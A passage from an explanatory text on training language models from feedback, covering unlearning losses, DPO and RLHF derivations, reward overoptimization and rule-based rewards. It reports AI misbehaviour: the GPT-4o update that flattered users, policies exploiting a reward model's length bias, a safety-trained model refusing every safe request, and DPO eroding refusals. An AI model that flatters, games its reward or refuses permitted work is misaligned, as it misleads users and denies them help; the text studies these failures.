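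Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that this quickly ruins a model. Its general ability drops to zero, and it starts to write gibberish. Their replacement compares the current probability of an unwanted answer with its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before the training:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\ln\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

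They derived it from direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss for pairs of preferred and rejected answers, by dropping the preferred answer. The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight,

$$W=\frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta}+p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

which is 1 at the start and approaches zero as the answer becomes rare. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and the method turns back into gradient ascent. The table compares the push on the score of "60" as training makes it rarer, with $\beta=1$ and a starting probability of 0.70.

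| Loss | "60" at 0.70 | "60" at 0.07 | "60" at 0.007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.007 |

The gradient of the unlikelihood loss already shrinks as the text becomes less likely, so negative preference optimization fixes a problem with gradient ascent that unlikelihood training doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple classifier, the weights drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under negative preference optimization.

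Negative preference optimization was also tested on a language model with seven billion weights that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and then had to forget some of them. A method passed if a statistical test found no significant difference between the resulting model's answers and those of a model never trained on the forgotten authors. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, only negative preference optimization combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors passed while keeping most of the model's other abilities. Gradient ascent failed, with or without the extra training.

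A method that succeeds at unlearning can still fail at correction. When asked about a forgotten author, the best model wrote fluent sentences with false details. That is fine for unlearning, because a model never trained on text about the author would do much the same. But a shop gains nothing if its refund assistant replaces "60" with another invented deadline.

Pushing down text that is already unlikely can also harm answers that nobody marked. Suppose the refund assistant gives "90" a probability of 0.60, "30" 0.39 and "60" only 0.01, and the shop applies gradient ascent to "60". One step lowers "60" from 0.010 to 0.002, which frees little probability. But the step also raises the score of "90" by 0.60 and that of "30" by only 0.39. As a result, the probability of "90" rises to 0.65, and that of "30", the right answer, falls to 0.34. After five steps "90" has 0.94 and "30" has 0.06. A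 step on the unlikelihood loss would hardly change any of the three probabilities.

Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They use it to explain why running DPO for too long on answers that the current model didn't write can make even the preferred answers less likely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, links the effect to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model was already unlikely to give. DPO pushes less on pairs that contain them, but often still too much.

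### Training on wrong answers alone

These results suggest that negative feedback is risky without good examples alongside it. But Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, found that a model can improve at mathematics by training only on its mistakes. They gave two Qwen models 7,500 problems, sampled eight solutions to each, and used a program to check the final answers. One version of the training only raised the probability of right solutions, while another only lowered the probability of wrong ones.

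The table gives the seven-billion-weight model's results on the MATH and AIME 2025 tests. Pass@1 is the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, and Pass@256 is the percentage solved in at least one of 256 attempts. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method that uses both right and wrong solutions.

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME, Pass@1 | AIME, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
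| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with right solutions at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong solutions gave nearly all of PPO's gain on MATH when the model had one attempt per problem. It also preserved the variety of the model's solutions, which training on correct solutions reduced. The differences on AIME are weaker evidence because the test has only 30 problems, so a gap of 6.6 points is two problems.

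The result is less paradoxical than it sounds. Every solution is either right or wrong, so

$$\sum_{\text{wrong }y}p_\theta(y\mid x)=1-\sum_{\text{right }y}p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Lowering the total probability of wrong solutions is therefore the same as raising the total probability of right ones, and the two losses have the same gradient when computed over all possible solutions. They differ in practice because the program draws only eight solutions per problem. Training on the right solutions it drew raises their probability and lowers that of all others, including other right solutions. Training on the wrong ones it drew lowers their probability and distributes the freed probability among the remaining solutions.

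Zhu and colleagues' experiment differs in several ways from the cases that went badly. The model wrote the solutions itself during training, so a solution with probability 0.01 came up about once in a hundred samples, and training rarely pushed it down. With a fixed dataset, training can push down the same rare answer in every pass. Zhu and colleagues also minimise the probability itself, which gives a gradient of $p_c(1-p_c)$. A token with probability 0.98 gets a push of only about 0.02, so common words in a wrong solution stay likely, unlike with the unlikelihood loss.

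Automatic checking matters just as much. If a program could check every refund answer, it would mark "90" as wrong whenever the assistant gave it. The average gradients would then be +0.14 for "60", −0.16 for "30" and +0.02 for "90", so training would lower the scores of both wrong answers. The probability of "90" would still rise slightly at first, from 0.100 to 0.104 after one step of size 1, because the score of "60" falls faster, but it would drop towards zero as "30" became more likely. With customer feedback, the probability of "90" can keep rising until somebody complains about that answer. For many requests, such as a letter of condolence, no program can check whether an answer is right.

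The models also had a good deal of relevant ability before training. The smaller one, Qwen3-4B, solves 94.5% of MATH problems in one attempt when it works through them at length before answering. Zhu and colleagues turned off this longer reasoning and trained the model on wrong solutions alone, which brought it to 94.0%. Training on right solutions didn't improve it. They conclude that negative feedback refines what a model already knows and doesn't introduce new behaviour. If the shop adopted a new deadline of 14 days, and the assistant gave "14" almost no probability, rejecting its other answers would teach it the deadline very slowly, and one corrected example would help far more.

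Later work suggests that training on a model's own answers doesn't remove the danger entirely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis of the squeezing effect to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains on fresh samples from the model. It also introduces a score that can identify harmful tokens before an update.

Two works propose weakening the push instead of abandoning it. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that weakening the push on rejected answers markedly reduces squeezing. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) argues that pushing answers down is often informative and does harm only when a rejected answer is already extremely improbable, so it weakens the push only for those answers. It also reproduces squeezing in a simple classifier, which supports the view that squeezing comes from how scores turn into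 probabilities and not from anything peculiar to language.

This makes the two sets of findings easier to reconcile, but it's still unclear how far the result in mathematics extends. *Gradient-Gated DPO* deals with pairs that include a preferred answer, but a customer's thumbs-down comes without one, and often without a program to check the next attempt.

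## Preference comparisons as a training objective

Unlike a thumbs-down, a comparison gives developers a better answer to train towards, but it doesn't show how much better that answer is. If a reviewer picks "30" over "60", developers still need a rule for how much to raise the probability of "30" and lower that of "60". Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets this rule from a second model trained to score answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the comparisons directly in the loss, without a second model.

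### Turning choices into scores

RLHF usually starts from a model that has had supervised fine-tuning. In the procedure that *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes, this model writes two answers to each prompt and a person picks the better one. A reward model then learns to predict these choices. It is often a copy of the fine-tuned model with an added layer that outputs a single score, $r(x,y)$, for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$.

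The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, connects scores to choices. It assumes that people prefer an answer $y_w$ to an answer $y_l$ (the winner and the loser) with probability

$$P(y_w\succ y_l)=\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

If "30" scores 1 and "60" scores 0, people should choose "30" 73% of the time. With a difference of 3, they should choose it 95% of the time. The loss for the reward model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice:

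$$L_R=-\ln\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\bigr)$$

Suppose 100 reviewers compare the two refund answers and 80 choose "30". The average loss is lowest when the scores differ by 1.39, because σ(1.39) is 0.80. If all 100 choose "30", the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so no finite difference minimizes it. The reward model therefore learns that one answer is only slightly better from disagreement among reviewers. But twenty reviewers who choose "60" because they misread the policy page affect the scores exactly as much as twenty who have a good reason to choose it.

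The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to all of those scores would leave the loss unchanged, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself.

### Training on the scores

The next step trains the language model, which in this setting is called the policy, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

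averaged over prompts. Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model, and $\beta$ sets the cost of moving away from it. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy could end up giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

An answer is made of discrete tokens, so there is no way to change one slightly and see how the score responds. The policy gradient avoids this problem with the identity

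$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\bigl[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\ln p_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

The program samples answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the log-probability of each answer in proportion to its score.

This works badly if all the scores are large. Suppose the reward model gives "30" a score of 11 and the other deadlines 10. Training then pushes up every answer the program samples, right or wrong. Over a great many samples the pushes mostly cancel, because raising one answer lowers the others, but a small batch would largely reinforce whatever it happened to contain. Developers therefore subtract a baseline that depends only on the prompt. The result is the advantage:

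$$A(x,y)=r(x,y)-b(x)$$

The baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged and makes it less noisy. In GRPO, the reinforcement learning method mentioned earlier, the baseline is the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. Suppose two of ten answers to the refund prompt correctly say "30" and score 1, while the other eight are wrong and score 0. The average is 0.2. Subtracting it gives the right answers an advantage of 0.8 and the wrong ones −0.2, so training makes the wrong answers less likely even though their scores weren't negative. If all ten are right, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on training.

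PPO, the older standard method, often uses a learned prediction of the reward as its baseline. It can take several training steps on the same batch of answers because it limits the effect of tokens whose probability has changed a lot since sampling.

### The best policy for a given reward

The objective has an exact solution. Define

$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

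Substituting this into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second is zero only when the policy equals $p^*$. So $p^*$ is the best policy.

In the refund question, suppose "30" has a reward of 1 and the other answers have a reward of 0, with $\beta=0.5$. The factor for "30" is then $e^2=7.39$, the same as its weight in the earlier reward-weighted regression example, so the probabilities are also the same: 0.65 for "30", 0.31 for "60" and 0.04 for "90".

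The best policy still gives a wrong deadline a third of the time because the objective also penalizes change from the original assistant. The original has an average reward of 0.20 and no penalty, so it scores 0.20. An assistant that always said "30" would have a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.80, so it would score slightly less than the original. The best policy scores 0.41. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 reduces the penalty for change, and the best policy then says "30" with probability 0.9998.

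Developers often include the penalty in each answer's reward, which becomes $r-\beta\ln(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$. At the solution above, this equals 0.41 for all three deadlines, so every advantage is zero and training stops there.

### Removing the reward model

Computing $p^*$ directly is impractical for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around this by solving the formula for the reward:

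$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{p^*(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The last term is the same for both, so it cancels. Replacing $p^*$ with the policy in training gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

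This is the reward model's loss with an implied reward, $\hat r=\beta\ln(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$, in place of a learned one. In the solution for the refund question, "30" has an implied reward of 0.59 and "60" has −0.41, so the difference is 1, as it should be.

DPO needs no reward model and no sampling during training, only a fixed set of comparisons and the reference model. Its gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of

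$$\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$$

The weight is large when the rejected response has a higher implied reward than the preferred one, and it shrinks once the preferred response's reward is clearly higher. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate without this weighting.

The DPO team's early results favoured their method over PPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Human judges chose DPO's summary over PPO's 58% of the time. The models had at most six billion weights, and the PPO results depend on how well the team tuned PPO. For dialogue, the team couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to do better than Pythia-2.8B, a smaller model that had only been pretrained.

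### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss falls whenever the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's probability rises, even if both probabilities fall. The table shows the loss for the comparison of "30" with "60" when $\beta=0.1$.

| Policy | "60" | "30" | "90" | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.693 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.643 |
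| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.632 |

Policy B has the lowest loss, even though the right answer is half as likely as before and the assistant gives a wrong deadline nine times in ten.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred answers during training. This can be harmless, for instance if the probability moves to a paraphrase. But when they trained small models on one prompt at a time, with single-word answers, the probability often moved to words with the opposite meaning. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that rose most. Similarly, "No" and "Never" became more likely when Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes".

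Their explanation starts from the last layer, which has a weight vector $w_j$ for each token and a representation $h$ of the text so far. DPO moves $h$ in the direction $w_{30}-w_{60}$. If the two vectors are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and moving $h$ in the remaining direction may raise some third token's score more than either of theirs. For example, if this move raises the score of "90" by 3.2 for every 1 it adds to "30", and leaves "60" unchanged, the probabilities match those of policy B once "30" has gained 1.25.

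The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained two models with the sole aim of making them refuse unsafe requests. They had the models write pairs of answers to such requests, and preferred refusals to answers that complied. Both models already refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Training on these pairs reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

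Keeping only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least alike, as measured by the models' internal representations, prevented the drop. Adding the ordinary fine-tuning loss on preferred answers also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Edit distance didn't predict displacement, which is somewhat reassuring for developers who want to use small corrections as comparisons, although they should still check that the corrected answers become more likely.

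A simpler remedy in the refund example is to have a reviewer also compare "30" with "90". Policy B's loss on the new pair is 0.84, against 0.66 for policy A, and B no longer looks better overall. Nobody can compare every possible answer in advance, but a developer who samples new answers during training would soon notice a policy that outputs "90" most of the time, and could have that answer judged.

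### Judgements without a pair

Users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rarely see a second answer. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), introduced by Ethayarajh and colleagues in 2024, adapts DPO's implied reward to such single judgements. It compares $\hat r$ with a baseline $z$, which is $\beta$ times an estimate of the policy's current KL divergence from the reference model:

$$L_{\text{up}}=1-\sigma(\hat r-z),\qquad L_{\text{down}}=1-\sigma(z-\hat r)$$

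Developers can weight the two losses differently, which helps when one kind of click is much rarer. Both losses start at 0.5, where $\hat r = z$ and the push on the policy is strongest. The push fades as $\hat r$ moves away from $z$ in either direction, so a click that goes strongly against what the policy has learned has little effect. This limits the damage from mistaken clicks but also slows the learning of difficult corrections. KTO has the same weakness as other losses that make text less likely, since a thumbs-down on "60" doesn't determine whether "30" or "90" should replace it.

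### When a separate reward model helps

A reward model trained on the same comparisons as DPO can't contain more information about people's preferences than those comparisons do. But it can score new answers as the policy changes, so developers can keep collecting comparisons without asking people to make them.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much sampling new answers during training affects the results. They trained a Llama model with eight billion weights using DPO, on answers sampled either once in advance or repeatedly from the updated model, and compared this with GRPO. The same reward model judged the chat answers in every run, and a program checked the mathematics answers. The table gives the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by GPT-4, and the accuracy on Math500.

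| Training | Chat | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| DPO, answers sampled in advance | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| DPO, sampling model updated every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| DPO, sampling model updated every step | 83.1% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 58.1% |

Using recently generated answers mattered much more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. The answers didn't have to be completely up to date, so a developer can generate them in parallel with training. Adding the ordinary fine-tuning loss to DPO didn't help on the mathematics problems. The team attributes this to the preferred answers not having become much less likely without it.

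In the chat experiments, the reward model favoured long answers and the policies learned to exploit this, so the researchers had to correct for length when choosing which version of each model to keep. Training on chat alone reduced accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, while training on chat and mathematics together raised it to 57.3%.

New answers may not fully explain the gap between training on fixed data and training on repeatedly refreshed data. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) identifies the explicit reward model as a substantial factor and recommends training on its estimated probabilities instead of a bare verdict for each pair. This could help because, under the Bradley–Terry loss, a verdict that "30" wins pushes the two implied rewards apart without limit, while a probability of 0.73 pushes them toward a difference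 of 1.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out when RLHF or DPO should perform better. With unlimited comparisons, and with models flexible enough to represent both the true reward and the best policy, the two methods reach the same result. If only the policy model is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, because it can use accurate reward scores to search for the best policy that model can represent. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF, because it doesn't depend on a reward model. If both are too limited, either method can perform better.

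Another argument for using a reward model when comparisons are scarce is that it only has to score finished answers, whereas a policy has to predict at each token which continuations will lead to a good answer. In a simplified two-token task, the true reward depends on $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the error of the best reward estimate shrinks roughly as $k\ln d/n$, while the error of DPO, which trains the policy directly, shrinks roughly as $d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, DPO would need about 14 times as many comparisons to reach the same error, ignoring constants.

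Their own experiments used GPT-2 Large (774 million weights) and agreed with these predictions. RLHF did better when they limited the policy by freezing half its layers, and DPO did better when they trained only the last parts of the reward model. These models are tiny by current standards, although the team also cites larger studies in which RLHF outperformed DPO when it had a good reward signal.

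Sampling new attempts during training is expensive when an agent needs many steps to research one question, so *OffSeeker* (2026) trains such an agent with DPO on about 21,000 pairs prepared in advance. A language model scores several attempts at each task, and each of the two best is paired with each of the two worst.

### Optimising too far

Both methods rely on an estimate of what people want, and training can exploit the errors in that estimate. Suppose the reward model correctly scores "60" at 0 and "30" at 1, but wrongly scores "90" at 1.5 because its training data had few comparisons involving that answer. The table shows the best policy under these scores as the penalty gets weaker.

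| $\beta$ | KL divergence | "60" | "30" | "90" | Average score from the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 1.07 |
| 0.25 | 1.55 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 1.37 |
| 0.1 | 2.22 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.49 |

The reward model's score rises from each row of the table to the next, but the probability of the right answer, "30", rises and then collapses. Training first improves the policy by taking probability mostly from "60", but later it takes probability from "30" as well. A developer who chose a policy only by the score in the last column would pick the worst one in the table.

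Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first measured this pattern carefully. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. The team then optimised policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

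$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta' d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta'\ln d)$$

for best-of-$n$ selection and reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ depend on the reward model, and $\beta'$ is unrelated to the penalty. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta'$ and then falls. The team chose this formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

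Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger policy didn't over-optimise more. The KL penalty, which is standard practice, allowed a higher score from the small reward model at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. In effect it only stopped training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

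Random errors explain only part of the damage. If a reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and the two vary equally, then picking high-scoring answers selects for noise as much as for quality, so half of the apparent gain is real. With normally distributed errors, the true score would still never fall. Since it did fall, the reward models must have made larger or more systematic mistakes on unusual answers, as with "90" in the table.

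Leaving out the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar losses, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting the loss for answer length didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

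Gao and colleagues couldn't find an equally clean rule for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}}$$

The theory assumes that each answer's true quality is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The best of $m$ draws lies about $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard deviations above the average, and $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers. A policy can't do better than choose the best answer it has information about, so raising $K$ far beyond $\ln M$ adds risk without further gain.

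By this rule, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million would raise the ceiling by only 41%. The team tested it with a gold reward model with 70 billion weights, up to 300,000 comparisons, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. As in Gao and colleagues' work, a model replaced human judges, so the test provides little evidence about the systematic faults of human judges.

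### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In those experiments, the gold model's choices were correct by definition, but human feedback can favour the wrong answer. When it does, a better reward model only learns the mistake more accurately.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

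OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

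The refund assistant shows how changing the weights on two reward signals can do this. Suppose the primary reward gives "30" a score of 1, customers' clicks give "90" a score of 1 because people like generous deadlines, and all other scores are 0. With $\beta=0.1$ and 30% of the weight on clicks, the best policy outputs "30" 99% of the time. With 60% of the weight on clicks, it outputs "30" 21% of the time and "90" 78%. Neither signal has changed, and customers would click thumbs-up more often.

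This also helps to explain why OpenAI's checks failed. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that had gone into the reward, so it was poorly suited to revealing flaws in that feedback. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the update based on the users' reactions.

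OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and doesn't report an experiment that removed the thumbs signal but kept the other changes, so it is uncertain how much the signal contributed to the sycophancy. The company also notes that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The later account adds tests for sycophancy before release and a commitment to block a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. For the refund assistant, the equivalent would be to ask customers again after they had tried to return something on day 80.

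## Feedback written as code, rules and tests

One rule can label thousands of answers, but a mistake in the rule is repeated wherever it applies. Suppose the shop has a program mark 10,000 logged answers as right if they contain "30 days" and wrong if they don't. If 500 of them are about exchanges, which have a 60-day deadline, the program marks every correct exchange answer as wrong. A reviewer who mislabels 5% of the answers at random also makes about 500 mistakes, but only about 25 of them are on exchange answers. A model trained on her labels could still learn the 60-day deadline, because about 95% of her exchange labels are correct, while a model trained on the program's labels would learn that the deadline is 30 days.

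### Rules that label data

In *Snorkel* (2017), Ratner, Bach and colleagues describe a system that turns such rules into training data. The user writes labelling functions, short programs that each label an example or abstain. Zelikman gives the example of a medical expert whose function labels any symptom containing "pneumo" as abnormal. The functions can be crude and can contradict each other. Snorkel estimates how accurate each one is, combines their outputs into a probability for each label, and trains a model on the result.

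If the functions make independent errors and both labels are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the best way to merge the votes:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{votes})}=\sum_j v_j\ln\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}$$

Here $a_j$ is the accuracy of function $j$, and $v_j$ is 1 if it votes "right", −1 if it votes "wrong" and 0 if it abstains. Suppose one function compares the assistant's deadline with the current policy page and is correct 90% of the time. Two others look for complaints and for phrases from old help pages, and each is correct 60% of the time. Their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. If the first votes "wrong" and the others vote "right", the sum is −1.39, so the answer is wrong with probability 0.80. A simple majority vote would have labeled it right. Over many answers, the majority would be correct 79% of the time and the weighted vote 90%.

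Snorkel keeps the uncertainty when it trains the final model, so the loss on this answer is 0.80 times the loss for the label "wrong" plus 0.20 times the loss for "right". The final model can also label examples on which every function abstains. In one medical task, all 33 functions abstained on a sentence linking magnesium to a muscle disease, but the trained network classified it correctly.

The accuracies are harder to get, since nobody has labelled the data. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, showed that three independent functions are enough to calculate them. Let $Y$ be the true label, 1 or −1, and let $c_j=\mathbb{E}[v_jY]$, which equals $2a_j-1$ for a function that always votes. For independent functions, the average product of two votes is

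$$\mathbb{E}[v_iv_j]=c_i\,c_j$$

The left side depends only on how often the two functions agree, so anyone can measure it. Three functions give three such equations, and solving them gives

$$|c_1|=\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[v_1v_2]\;\mathbb{E}[v_1v_3]}{\mathbb{E}[v_2v_3]}}$$

In the refund example, the first function agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time. The products are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, so $|c_1|$ is 0.8 and the estimated accuracy is 0.9, which is correct. The equations don't show whether a function is usually right or usually wrong, so the method assumes that the functions are better than chance on average. When some functions are weak, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the agreement rates. If the shop measured the 52% agreement rate as 53%, a typical error with 2,500 examples, the estimated accuracy would fall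 to 0.83.

Correlated functions distort the accuracy estimates much more. Suppose the third function is a copy of the second. They always agree, so the formula gives them an accuracy of 100% and the best function only 58%. Ratner and colleagues give a similar case with ten functions. Five are copies of each other and no better than a coin toss, while the other five are independent and 99% accurate. A model that assumes all ten are independent estimates the accuracy of the copies at 100% and that of the good functions at 50%.

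Users often write near-copies of a function without noticing, for example two functions that search for similar phrases. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017) presents a method for finding dependent functions from their votes alone. Ratner and colleagues applied the method to 125 functions that different people had written for one task. Accounting for the strongest correlations brought the combined labels to an F1 score of 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best individual's functions. F1 combines the share of a system's findings that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

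Those functions came from a user study in which 14 researchers, most with medical or biological backgrounds, wrote rules for finding married couples in news articles. They spent seven hours on a course, including two and a half hours writing functions. Ratner and colleagues compared the resulting models with ones trained on seven hours of labels from crowdworkers. The average F1 score was 30.4 with the functions and 20.9 with the labels, and eight participants' functions did at least as well as the labels. Participants' scores ranged from 12.0 to 48.7. All the participants could program in Python, so the study doesn't show that people who can't program would do as well.

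### Rules as part of the reward

A rule can also enter the objective as part of the reward in reinforcement learning. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, tried this at OpenAI after finding that human comparisons could fail to reflect the intended rules. When annotators ranked answers about self-harm, some favoured those with a US hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. The first model trained on annotators' safety data refused every safe request in the evaluation, because too few comparisons ranked a helpful answer above a refusal.

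Their method breaks a policy into propositions that are easy to check, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language". A language model acts as grader and estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each proposition is true of an answer. The total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{helpful}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from an ordinary reward model trained on judgements of helpfulness. To set the weights $w_i$, the team had a model write good and bad answers to each request and ranked them by the policy. The loss for a better answer $a$ and a worse answer $b$ is

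$$\max\bigl(0,\;1+R_{\text{total}}(b)-R_{\text{total}}(a)\bigr)$$

so it is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1.

This can repair the reward model that wrongly scored "90" at 1.5, "30" at 1 and "60" at 0. The shop adds the proposition "the deadline differs from the current policy" with a weight of −1.5. The scores become 0 for "90", 1 for "30" and −1.5 for "60", so the loss is zero on both comparisons with "30". With $\beta=0.25$, the best policy now outputs "30" 99% of the time, up from 21%.

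OpenAI's version used about 20 features for each type of request. People labelled only 518 answers to tune the grader's instructions. Members of the team then judged answers to 353 requests without knowing which model had written each answer.

| Safety training | Answers free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% |
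| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training with the rules gave a better balance than training on the human data, even after the team had corrected the comparisons that caused the blanket refusals. But the answers were less safe, including on a larger set of unsafe requests from real users. Judged by the rules, 96.0% of answers to these requests contained nothing unsafe after training with the rules, compared with 99.8% after training on human comparisons.

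The method also needs a capable grader. The smallest model tested judged propositions correctly 44% of the time and the largest 94%. Mu and colleagues expect rules to work less well for something like essay quality, where the propositions are hard to write.

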